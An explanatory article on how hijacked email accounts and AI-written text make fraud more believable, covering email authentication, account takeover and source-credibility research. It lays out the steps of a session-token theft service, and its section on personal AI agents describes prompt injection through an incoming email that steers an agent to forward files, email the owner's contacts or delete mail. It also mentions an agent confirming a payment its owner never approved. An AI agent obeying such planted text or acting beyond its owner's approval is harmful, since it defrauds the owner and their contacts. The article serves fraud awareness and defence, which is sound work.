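# How hijacked trusted accounts make AI-generated deception more believable

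## What a trusted channel vouches for, and how it is taken over

People judge a message partly by who seems to have sent it, and email fraud works largely by exploiting this habit. For example, a thief might sign in to the mailbox of a small manufacturer's managing director and email a clerk in the accounts department, saying that a supplier has changed banks and the next invoice should be paid to a new account. The email comes from the director's real address, continues last month's thread about the same supplier, and ends with the usual signature.

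Something similar happened in 2018 to Unatrac Holding, the export sales office for Caterpillar machinery. According to the US Justice Department's *Nigerian National Sentenced to Prison for $11 Million Global Fraud Scheme*, a phishing email tricked a Unatrac executive into giving fraudsters login details. They then sent wire transfer requests with fake invoices attached, and nearly $11 million went overseas. The department did not specify whether the requests came from the executive's own mailbox.

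The clerk's reasons for believing the email have little to do with its content. The name, address, thread and signature are source cues, or signs of who a message comes from. A logo, voice or writing style can also be a source cue. The clerk uses these cues to judge source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the apparent sender is. The mailbox is a trusted channel, an account or line of communication that people already rely on. People rely on it because it has carried genuine messages for years, and anyone who takes over the account benefits from that trust.

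Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud that uses a hijacked or imitated business email identity to redirect money or obtain data. The FBI noted in *Business Email Compromise* (2024) that the criminals frequently get into legitimate accounts, by trickery or hacking, and that some ask for employees' personal information instead of money. Victims reported about $3 billion in BEC losses to the FBI for 2025.

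To send a false message in the managing director's name, a thief can forge the director's address, register one that looks like it, get into the real account, or cause the director's own AI assistant to send the message. A careful clerk has different things to check in each case.

### Forged addresses and email authentication

Forging a sender's address without controlling the account, known as spoofing, is easy because the underlying email protocols don't restrict which domain (the part of an address after the @) a sending computer may claim (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). It is much like writing somebody else's return address on an envelope.

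Thieves sometimes break into email accounts and also forge addresses. The Justice Department's *Nigerian National Sentenced for His Role in Multi-Million Dollar Business Email Compromise* describes a 2017 scheme in which the conspirators got into their targets' email accounts, then sent false wiring instructions from forged addresses. They tried to steal at least $10.4 million and got about $2.4 million.

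Three technical checks, together known as email authentication, work against forgery:

1. **SPF.** The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server compares the list with the server that is delivering the message. The domain it checks is the one in the delivery instructions that servers exchange, which the reader normally never sees.
2. **DKIM.** The sending side adds a cryptographic signature in the name of a domain, and the receiving server verifies it.
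3. **DMARC.** The receiving server checks that a domain which passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the "From" line, which the reader does see. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for mail that fails: deliver it as usual, quarantine it or reject it.

The match matters because anybody, including a criminal, can register a domain, publish an SPF list for it and get an SPF pass. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, by Herr and Levine, the current text of the standard, explains this and the limits of a DMARC pass. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of that domain. It does not validate the part of the address before the @, so messages from a managing director's address and a trainee's address at the same firm get the same pass. It also does not assess the message itself. S/MIME is meant to authenticate one user to another,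 but DMARC leaves it out, mainly because distributing the necessary keys to everybody has proved so hard.

A clerk who receives a forged message can therefore look for a failed check, either as a warning in the mail program or in the message's technical headers, and for a reply address that differs from the sender's. Whether a warning appears depends on the mail provider. Loeffler (2018), in *Computer science researcher meets updated phishing attacks head on*, reported that Gang Wang's team at Virginia Tech sent forged emails to accounts at 35 popular services. Most services, including Gmail and iCloud, delivered mail that had failed authentication unless the forged domain's policy was to reject it, and only six displayed any warning. In the team's test with users, 26.1% of those who received a phishing email without a warning clicked the link, against 17.9% of those who saw a warning, a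 reduction of less than a third. These figures date from 2018, when only 5% of the million most popular domains had DMARC.

### Look-alike addresses

A thief who cannot spoof a company's domain can buy a similar one. In *Ohio Man Sentenced for Large-Scale Multi-National Business Email Compromise Scams*, the Justice Department described fraudsters who bought domain names very similar to those of the victim companies. They then posed in emails as the employees who controlled the companies' finances and told staff, customers and partners where to send money.

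Authentication does not help here, because the thief owns the look-alike domain and can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it correctly. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address visually similar domains. It also does not address the display name, which is free text beside the address where a sender can write anything, including the managing director's name.

But the address is wrong, and the clerk can see this by comparing it letter by letter with one from earlier correspondence. The FBI recommends this check, especially on phones, and advises employers to set staff computers to show full addresses. A look-alike account also has no history with the clerk, although a thief who has seen real correspondence can paste an old exchange under a new message.

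### Account takeover and the stolen session

In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of a real account and poses as its owner. Messages from the account have the correct address and pass every authentication check because the firm's own servers sent them. When a wave of these break-ins hit New Zealand's financial firms, Tom Roberts of the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that phishing emails from a business's genuine address are hard to spot because "they will look legitimate" (NCSC New Zealand, *More businesses hit by email account compromises*, 2026).

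The thief can also read the mailbox, and so learn which invoice is due and how the account's owner and their business partners address each other. According to the Justice Department's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants*, a group that stole more than $38 million entered victims' accounts, watched their correspondence about real transactions, and posed as trusted business partners to redirect the payments.

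NCSC Ireland's *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025) lists several warning signs: unexpected changes to payment instructions, urgency or secrecy, slightly altered addresses, odd language, and requests to bypass the normal process. After a takeover, the address no longer helps the clerk spot the fraud, and a language model can clean up the grammar. But the clerk can still see that the request changes where money goes, and the Irish guidance says any such change should prompt a phone call. This is an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a second channel that the attacker does not control. Replying to the message to ask whether it is genuine does not count, because the thief will answer. The UK NCSC's leaflet *Business email compromise* suggests a text message, a call, a letter or a conversation in person.

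Many firms protect accounts with a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Thieves get past it by stealing the session cookie or token that the service gives the browser when a user signs in. The browser sends this small piece of data with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again. Anyone with a copy can usually act as the signed-in user.

Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) is an account of a criminal service that sold this kind of theft ready-made, from about $120 for ten days. It worked as follows:

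1. The victim follows a link to a fake sign-in page and types in a password.
2. The fake page immediately passes the password to the real service.
3. The real service responds with a genuine request for the second factor, and the fake page shows the victim the same request.
4. The victim completes it, and the fake page relays the answer.
5. The real service, satisfied, issues a session cookie. The thief's server sits in the middle and keeps it.

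The victim completes both steps of the login correctly, so the thief doesn't have to guess or break anything. Changing the password afterwards does not lock the thief out unless someone also cancels the open sessions. While they had access, thieves set mailbox rules, registered their own authenticator apps, and sent more phishing emails from the stolen accounts. Many of the emails that led victims to the fake pages came from hijacked accounts, in existing threads. Microsoft, Europol and others have since disrupted the phishing service, which had been reaching more than 500,000 organisations a month.

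Attackers continued to use the method after that disruption. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations between April 14 and 16, 2026. The emails accused recipients of breaching a code of conduct and passed authentication because they came from domains that the attackers probably owned. A notice at the top said the message had come "through an authorized internal channel". An attached PDF led recipients through two CAPTCHA puzzles (tests meant to keep out automated visitors) to a Microsoft sign-in, where the attackers' server collected the token, which could give them control of a real mailbox.

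### The owner's own AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions with tools. Personal agents are now consumer products. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among their tasks. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot works through the apps its user connects, and the user chooses what it may do on its own. An agent with permission to send email can send a false message from its owner's account even if no thief has signed in.

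One way to bring this about is prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts against its owner's wishes. An attacker might write an ordinary-looking email with a passage that instructs any assistant reading it to forward certain files. This can work because language models receive their owner's instructions and the text of a stranger's email in the same form. As the UK's NCSC explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the models do not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. The NCSC likens the model to a "confusable deputy", a helper with real authority whom an outsider can talk into misusing it. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the post predicts that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

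*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes an attacker who needs only the victim's email address, without a stolen password, an infected computer or access to the agent's software. The attacker sends a message containing text meant to steer the agent's next action when the agent reads it during a task for its owner. The agent's permissions limit the harm. An agent that can only write drafts cannot email the owner's contacts, while one with permission to send and delete messages could email them and delete the owner's mail. An agent can also mislead people without an attacker, for instance by misreading an instruction and confirming a payment its owner never approved.

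To the clerk, the message looks just as it would after a takeover. It comes from the right address, passes authentication and appears in the familiar thread. After a break-in, a technician can find a sign-in from a strange place or a mailbox rule that nobody remembers setting. But an agent uses access that its owner granted, so the login record may show nothing unusual, and the evidence is in the sent folder and the agent's own log. A phone call to the managing director still settles the matter, as long as the managing director answers and not an assistant.

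### Amplification

How much does the apparent source add? Amplification is the extra belief or compliance that an identical message gets because it seems to come from a trusted source. Measuring it takes two groups of people, ideally formed at random, and one message. One group sees it as coming from the trusted source and the other as coming from somebody else:

$$\text{amplification} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{message}, \text{trusted source}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{message}, \text{other source})$$

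If 30 in 100 people do what an email asks when it bears their manager's name, and 10 in 100 do when the same email bears a stranger's name, the amplification is 20 percentage points. These figures are invented, but field experiments have measured real ones. Comparing the manager with a known company or a blank sender line, instead of a stranger, would give a different result. Real fraud campaigns do not give a clean measure, because a thief inside a mailbox usually writes a better-informed message as well as using a more trusted address.

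AI also contributes in ways that change the message or the number of messages but not the source. It makes text fluent and fits a message to one person's job, habits and recent correspondence, and it does both cheaply enough to write to thousands of people at once. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports the FBI's view that AI helps to make fraudulent content convincing and produces it at scale. To measure the effect of fluency or personalisation, a researcher would keep the sender fixed and vary the text. Sending more messages reaches more people but need not change the share who comply. Researchers cannot separate these effects using victims' complaints, since many victims never learn that AI was involved. The FBI thinks its count of AI-related fraud may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

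Testing whether a trusted sender adds more to AI-written deception than to human-written deception requires four groups, with human and AI text each coming from a trusted and an untrusted sender. Fluent AI text may increase the trusted sender's advantage by removing the clumsy phrasing that would have exposed a fraud even from a colleague's account. Or it may reduce that advantage by persuading so many people when it comes from a stranger that a familiar name adds less.

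### Why the clerk's trust is reasonable, and when it stops being so

A worked example with invented numbers shows how hijacking changes the worth of a genuine address. Suppose that one in ten requests to change bank details is fraudulent, and that 99% of genuine requests come from the real account. Compare a world in which 1% of the frauds also come from the real account with one in which hijacking has raised that share to 20%. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,000 are genuine and 1,000 are fraudulent:

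| | 1% of frauds use the real account | 20% of frauds use the real account |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests from the real account | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Fraudulent requests from the real account | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that a request from the real account is fraudulent | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Chance that a request from any other address is fraudulent | 92% | 90% |

The chance in the third row is the number of frauds from the real account divided by all requests from it, which is 10 out of 8,920 in one world and 200 out of 9,110 in the other. It rises about twentyfold, though the clerk sees the same email. The starting assumption that one request in ten is fraudulent hardly affects this increase. If only one in a thousand were, both chances would be far smaller, but the second would still be about twenty times the first.

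In the first world the clerk is right to trust a correct address, which cuts the chance of fraud from 10% to about 0.1%. In the second it cuts the chance only to 2.2%, though a wrong address is still an excellent reason to refuse. On a €50,000 invoice, the expected loss from paying without checking further is about €56 in the first world and about €1,100 in the second, which easily justifies a phone call. A clerk who formed habits in the first world can't tell from the email that those habits are out of date.

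AI changes this calculation by affecting the cues other than the address. Suppose 90% of genuine requests sound like the managing director but only 10% of frauds do, whichever address they come from. In the second world, if a clerk insists on both the right address and the right tone, 8,039 requests pass and 20 of them are frauds, so the chance that a request is fraudulent is about 0.25%. If the thief uses a language model and the managing director's sent mail to make 90% of frauds sound right too, 8,199 requests pass and 180 of them are frauds, which brings the chance back to 2.2%.

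## Laboratory experiments on the source of a message

Psychologists have measured amplification in experiments since the mid-twentieth century. Most used articles, recorded speeches or social media posts instead of the email a fraudster would use, and they asked people for opinions, never for money. But unlike in fraud records, the researchers chose the message and decided at random whose name went on it, so a reliable difference in belief has to come from the name.

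### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, set the pattern for later experiments. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on open questions: whether pharmacies should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955. Each article ended with the name of an author or magazine. For each topic, the researchers chose one source they expected the students to trust and one they expected them to distrust. For submarines, these were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

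Each article came in two versions, which used much the same facts to reach opposite conclusions. Either source could plausibly have written either version. The combinations of version and source were spread across the class in 24 different booklets.

Five days earlier, in what looked like a general opinion survey, the students had given their views on the four questions and rated a long list of sources. Oppenheimer seemed trustworthy to 93.7% of them and *Pravda* to 1.3%. To hide the link between the survey and the booklets, one of the researchers appeared as a guest lecturer and handed out the booklets as material for a talk on communication. The students answered opinion questions and a factual quiz right after reading, and again without warning four weeks later. Attendance was optional, and only 61 of the 223 students who took part at some point came to all three sessions, which left 244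 article readings for the main analysis.

The table gives the net change of opinion, which is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away from it. Hovland and Weiss reported the further change over the four weeks separately, and the last two columns add it to the first result.

| Topic (trusted source / distrusted source) | At once, trusted | At once, distrusted | Four weeks, trusted | Four weeks, distrusted |
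|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines (medical journal / pictorial magazine) | 22.6% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 20.0% |
| Submarines (Oppenheimer / *Pravda*) | 36.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| Steel (planning board bulletin / right-wing columnist) | 22.9% | −3.8% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Cinemas (*Fortune* / film-gossip columnist) | 12.9% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% | 12.3% | 13.9% |

Trusted names produced a net opinion change of 23.0% immediately after reading (28 of 122 readings), compared with 6.6% for distrusted names (8 of 122). A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the result comes from a small class of Yale students.

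On cinemas, the distrusted columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, with five net converts out of 30 against four out of 31. The difference may be just noise, or a film columnist may have seemed a reasonable authority on cinemas. About a fifth of the students had rated this columnist trustworthy, the highest share for any of the four distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss noted that results differed by topic and left the reasons to later research.

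The names affected whether the students accepted an article's conclusion, but not how much they learned from it. Students correctly answered an average of 3.36 out of four quiz questions on each article when the source was trusted and 3.26 when it was not. The researchers described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

The experiment had no neutral source, a limitation that Hovland and Weiss recognized. The 16.4-point difference could come from extra belief in Oppenheimer, rejection of *Pravda*, or both, and they thought rejection accounted for most of it. A clerk who gets a payment request from the managing director's hijacked mailbox might otherwise have received it from an unfamiliar address, which is much less suspect than a hostile government's newspaper. The advantage of a hijacked account over a stranger's could therefore be smaller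 than the Yale figures suggest.

### What was left after four weeks

By the second questionnaire, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, until the two were almost equal. Hovland and his colleagues had found a similar pattern in earlier research on army orientation films. They named it the sleeper effect, in which a message that people discount at first because they suspect its source becomes more persuasive over time.

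Hovland and Weiss explained it by proposing that readers forget the link between content and source faster than they forget the content itself. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted author, 93.4% could name the author straight after reading and 55.3% could four weeks later. The explanation required only that the name no longer came to mind when somebody raised the topic, not that readers had forgotten it completely.

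If that is right, a reminder of the source should bring the gap back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953, and their results appear in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*. Pooling requires a common unit, because one study may use a 5-point scale and another an 11-point scale. The usual choice is to take the difference between two groups' averages and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers call the result *d* or, in a closely related form, *g*:

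$$g = \frac{\text{average with trusted source} - \text{average with other source}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means the average person who heard the trusted source agreed more strongly than about 64% of the people who heard the other source. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

Kelman and Hovland found a difference of 0.35 between trusted and distrusted sources immediately after the message. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 among people who were not reminded of the source and 0.75 among people who were. People still trusted or distrusted the source, and they applied that judgment again when reminded of it.

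This fading does little to protect victims of payment fraud, because a clerk who believes a request acts on it within days. It could do harm after a false announcement from a hijacked public account. When the agency regains its account and disowns the post, readers have a reason to discount it, but they may remember the post after forgetting that reason. The Yale students knew their sources from the start, so the experiment did not test this situation. Still, the finding suggests that a correction should accompany the false claim each time it comes up, as Kelman and Hovland's reminder did.

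### When the name outweighs the argument

Later experiments on sources gave conflicting results, and around 1980 psychologists proposed dual-process accounts, in which people judge messages in two ways. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic readers, who work through the arguments, from heuristic readers, who apply a rule of thumb such as "experts can usually be trusted" and hardly look at the arguments. Because rules of thumb save effort but sometimes lead people wrong, Chaiken expected people to read systematically when a mistake would matter to them and to use rules of thumb when it would not.

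Her first experiment used 207 students at the University of Massachusetts. They read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should move to three terms a year. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, regardless of whether the administrator was pleasant. The others were persuaded more by the pleasant administrator than by the rude one, regardless of the number of arguments. In a second experiment, students with little at stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likable person than by five from an unlikable one.

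Readers can count six arguments without thinking about any of them, so they might have used the number itself as a rule of thumb. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised this objection and avoided it by keeping the number of arguments at eight and varying their quality. At the University of Missouri, 145 undergraduates heard a recording proposing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Strong versions cited statistics, for example that exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. Weak versions relied on opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

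The researchers told half the students that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and the other half that it came from a class at a local high school. All heard the same speaker. Finally, half believed the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half believed it would come in ten years. The table shows the average attitude towards the exam in standardised units, with higher scores more favourable. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

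| | Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam may come next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam may come in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The source had little effect on students who might have to sit the exam. Attributing the message to the Carnegie Commission instead of the school class raised their score by 0.03 when the arguments were strong and by 0.20 when they were weak, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it by more than 1. Among students with nothing at stake, the commission's name raised the score by 0.52 or 0.89, depending on the strength of the arguments, and stronger arguments raised it by only 0.15 or 0.52, depending on the source.

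As a check on their design, Petty and colleagues asked the students to rate how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. The Carnegie name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. If good content makes its author look competent, a language model that gives a stranger good arguments may also give them some of the credibility that a hijacked account would have provided.

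The meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues tested these ideas on a larger scale, with 53 sets of data and 4,502 participants. Trusted sources had an advantage of 0.35 over distrusted ones immediately after the message and 0.21 about two weeks later. The immediate advantage depended heavily on people's prior opinions and knowledge. Among people with no prior opinion on the issue, it was 0.75 for those who knew little about it and 0.46 for those who knew a good deal. Among people who already had an opinion, it was 0.33 or lower, however much they knew. The advantage was also larger when people saw the message only once. For those with no prior opinion, it was 0.78 after a single exposure and 0.53 after repeated exposure.

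The pooled data did not repeat the Missouri result on personal relevance. Among people with prior opinions, the effect of the source was 0.31 on topics of low relevance and 0.33 on topics of high relevance. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned relevance at random, because it compares whole studies that differ in much besides relevance. But it is a reason not to assume that high stakes always make people immune to a trusted name.

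### A payment request by these standards

Most of these conditions hold for the clerk in the opening example, who has been asked to pay a familiar supplier at a new bank. The clerk has no prior opinion about whether the supplier has changed banks, knows nothing that would settle the question, and receives the message once. Kumkale and colleagues found the largest source effect in these circumstances.

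It is harder to say how involved a clerk is in a payment request. The money belongs to the firm, and the fortieth invoice on a busy day may get very little thought, as in the situation where Chaiken's students relied on rules of thumb. But a clerk who sends €50,000 to a thief may lose a job over it, and so might examine the request as closely as the Missouri students examined the proposal for an exam they expected to take.

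Close examination helps when the content has a weakness to find. The Missouri students with something at stake rejected weak arguments even from the Carnegie Commission, and a careful clerk would likewise stop at a wrong invoice number or an unconvincing reason for the change of account. A thief who has read the mailbox and uses a language model can avoid both mistakes. The rest of the message only states that the supplier has a new account, and rereading that statement does not show the clerk whether it is true.

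Chaiken allowed that systematic readers can also use the source to help judge whether an argument is valid. A careful clerk may do the same with a payment request from a hijacked account, where the source is nearly all the evidence there is. A highly involved clerk might therefore study the address, find it correct, and pay with more confidence than a careless one. Involvement can help by prompting the clerk to phone someone and check, but none of these experiments gave people that option.

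### How large the effect is

Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, pooled 85 studies with 37,616 participants to find out what makes people consider information credible. Source credibility had a correlation of 0.42 with message credibility, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This was the second highest of twelve factors, after argument quality at 0.47.

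The figure of 0.42 combines two kinds of study. In surveys, where the same person rates both the source and the message, the correlation was 0.49. Generally trusting people rate both highly, which inflates the number. In experiments, where the researcher controls the source, the correlation was 0.26, equivalent to a *g* of roughly 0.5. The correlation for argument quality fell more, from 0.59 in surveys to 0.23 in experiments. For fluency, or how easily a text reads, the experimental correlation was 0.27.

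In controlled conditions, a credible source, a good argument and fluent prose had effects of about the same size. Language models can easily produce the argument and the prose, and an account takeover provides the source. Ou and Ho's figures don't show whether the three effects add up when combined, because each study typically varied only one or two of them. Testing this would take the four-group design described earlier.

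Experiments on social media give a slightly lower result. A 2026 preprint that pools 18 of them, with 14,188 participants, reports a *g* of 0.307 for cues that people use as shortcuts to credibility, which puts the average person who saw such a cue above about 62% of those who did not. This figure combines signs of who is speaking, such as an expert or official account, which had an effect of about 0.41, with signs of popularity, such as likes, which had an effect of about 0.19. The effects also tended to be smaller in more recent studies, perhaps because users have grown warier of such cues.

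These syntheses and the one by Kumkale and colleagues measured somewhat different things, because people can rate a message as credible without adopting its conclusion. Still, their experimental estimates for source cues lie between about a third and a half of a standard deviation, rising to around three quarters for people with no prior opinion and little knowledge. Results also vary widely among the individual studies behind each average. In Ou and Ho's data, the source correlation was 0.64 for health information and 0.41 for commercial information.

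### Labels that made little difference

Several recent experiments found that the source of a message had almost no effect, and they are large and careful enough that their results need explaining. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages supporting four policy proposals, on geoengineering, imports of medicines, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and they told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

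Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the margin of error included zero and extended no further than 2.9 points. The AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points. Overlooked labels don't explain these small differences, since 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed them. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it did not differ either. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about three points compared with the human label.

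Taken alone, this result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kumkale and colleagues, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which people had weak opinions, where source effects should be strongest. Part of the explanation is that both labels promised expertise. The experiment showed that readers ranked an expert AI about level with a human expert, but it provided little evidence about how they would have responded to a disreputable source such as *Pravda*. As Gallegos and colleagues noted, the messages were also full of evidence and reasoning, which readers could weigh without caring who had written them. They suggested that AI text in a more personal, human style might suffer a larger penalty.

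Publishers' names have shown a similar lack of effect. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 2,217 Americans real headlines formatted as Facebook posts. The ordinary version gave the publisher's web domain in grey text. For some participants, the researchers added a banner with the publisher's logo, and for others they removed all trace of the publisher. Neither change significantly affected whether people thought a headline was accurate or intended to share it.

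One possible reason is that the headlines already contained most of the information that the publisher's name could add. Dubious outlets tend to run dubious headlines, which readers can find implausible without seeing the logo. Hijacking breaks this link because a respected outlet's real account can then post a false statement that sounds ordinary. Readers cannot tell from the headline that something is wrong, so they have only the outlet's name to judge by. An experiment that pairs real headlines with their real publishers cannot measure how the name affects belief in that situation.

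Other work on AI labels has found effects, mostly modest ones. In the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, Kim, Lee and Park pooled 31 studies of news and found that AI labels slightly reduced the credibility of both the source and the message. The reduction was larger when a human had actually written the story. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. This pattern fits the dual-process accounts reasonably well.

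### Bad arguments with a human label

If readers neglect a source label because they can judge the argument, the label should matter more when the argument is hard to judge. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Label Over Logic*. They had 505 Americans read 32 comments on news stories and rate the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Depending on the group, the comments had no label or were labeled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. Humans had actually written all of them with AI assistance.

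For sound comments the label made no difference, and people gave them about 3.8 on average. For fallacious comments it made a large one:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Without a label, people marked the bad reasoning down by well over a point, but when they believed a human had written it, they marked it down by only about half a point. They also rated the supposed human author as more trustworthy and spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes against 28, which suggests that they checked less. They were no less confident in their judgments. This result does not contradict the one from Gallegos and colleagues, because Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge an argument's logic, and readers might rate the logic generously without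 adopting the conclusion.

The same study also had three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the comments under the same labels. Each model rated the fallacious comments below the sound ones, and none changed its ratings much from one label to another. Ratings varied far more between models than between labels. Gemini had the largest gap between sound and fallacious comments, with average ratings of 3.59 and 2.35, while GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments the highest average of the three, at 2.68.

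This result does not show that language models ignore who is speaking in general. The models rated the logic of short comments on neutral topics, and an author's identity is irrelevant to whether an inference is valid. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did respond to source labels when judging trustworthiness, and other work in which cues of authority swayed them. A model that handles email has to decide whether a request should be carried out. The sender's identity is relevant to that decision and sometimes decisive, so ignoring it would be a fault.

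### Arguments and requests

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of source cue. The labels "written by a human" and "written by an expert AI model" name only a type of author, and readers have no experience of that author being right or wrong. Oppenheimer and *Pravda* had reputations, which the students' ratings confirmed. A colleague's email account has something more specific, a record of earlier messages to the same reader, most of them true. The finding that AI labels barely affect persuasion is therefore not evidence that a familiar address barely affects it.

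Persuasion experiments may understate how much the source matters in a payment request, because they have mostly used arguments. An argument for paying college athletes gives reasons that a reader can weigh regardless of who wrote them. "Our supplier has changed banks, please use the account below" gives no reasons. It is testimony, and a reader who accepts it does so because of who sent it.

These experiments may also overstate the effect of a trusted source. Someone reading an article about submarines in a psychology experiment has no reason to suspect fraud, whereas many employees have heard about fake invoices and may be suspicious of a request to move money.

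### From opinions to payments

Nobody in these experiments lost anything by believing a false message. To see what the pooled effects would mean if they did carry over to actions, suppose that people differ in their willingness to act on a request, that this willingness follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a fixed threshold complies. A trusted source shifts the whole curve by *g* standard deviations, so that

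$$P(\text{comply} \mid \text{trusted}) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(\text{comply} \mid \text{other})) + g\big)$$

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it. If 10% would comply with a request from the less trusted source, a *g* of 0.3 raises this to about 16%, and a *g* of 0.75 raises it to about 30%. If half would comply anyway, the same two shifts give about 62% and 77%. The amplification in percentage points thus depends on how persuasive the message already was, and two studies with the same *g* can report quite different gains.

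These numbers are useful only to the extent that opinions on a questionnaire match decisions to pay, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Complying takes effort and exposes a clerk to blame, which may hold people back more than a survey would show. But paying invoices is a habit, so a clerk may pay without forming any opinion about the message.

Few laboratory studies used a source whom the reader knew personally. Most attributed their messages to the physicist Oppenheimer, a newspaper, a commission, an unknown administrator or an unnamed expert. A field experiment that sent phishing emails in the names of the recipients' own friends comes much nearer to a hijacked mailbox. A known sender shares business with the reader, writes in a familiar style and has a relationship with the reader that the reader wants to keep. Laboratory participants could doubt Oppenheimer without consequence,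 but a clerk who questions the managing director's instructions may have to explain why the next morning. An attacker who controls the managing director's account also benefits from that reluctance.

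## Field experiments with messages that seem to come from someone known

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students a phishing email that appeared to come from a friend and counted how many entered their university password. Other students got the same email from a stranger. Nobody had told the students about the experiment, so they behaved as they would have in a real attack. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues reported the results in *Social Phishing* (2005), which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2007.

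### A friend's name against a stranger's

The researchers collected lists of friends from public pages on social network sites, which gave them tens of thousands of relationships, and matched the names against the university's address book. From these they chose students aged 18 to 24 who had published a good deal about themselves. They sent 487 of the students an email forged to look as if it came from a friend, and another 94 received the message from an invented person with a university address. A link in the email led to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, although its web address clearly did not belong to the university. The researchers checked each password against the university's login service so they could tell whether it was real without storing it.

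When the email seemed to come from a friend, 349 of the 487 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from the stranger. The friend's name raised the success rate by 56 percentage points, to about 4.5 times the stranger's rate. Allowing for sampling error, the difference is between about 47 and 64 points. The ratio is less certain, between about 2.8 and 7.2, because only 15 people entered a password in response to the stranger.

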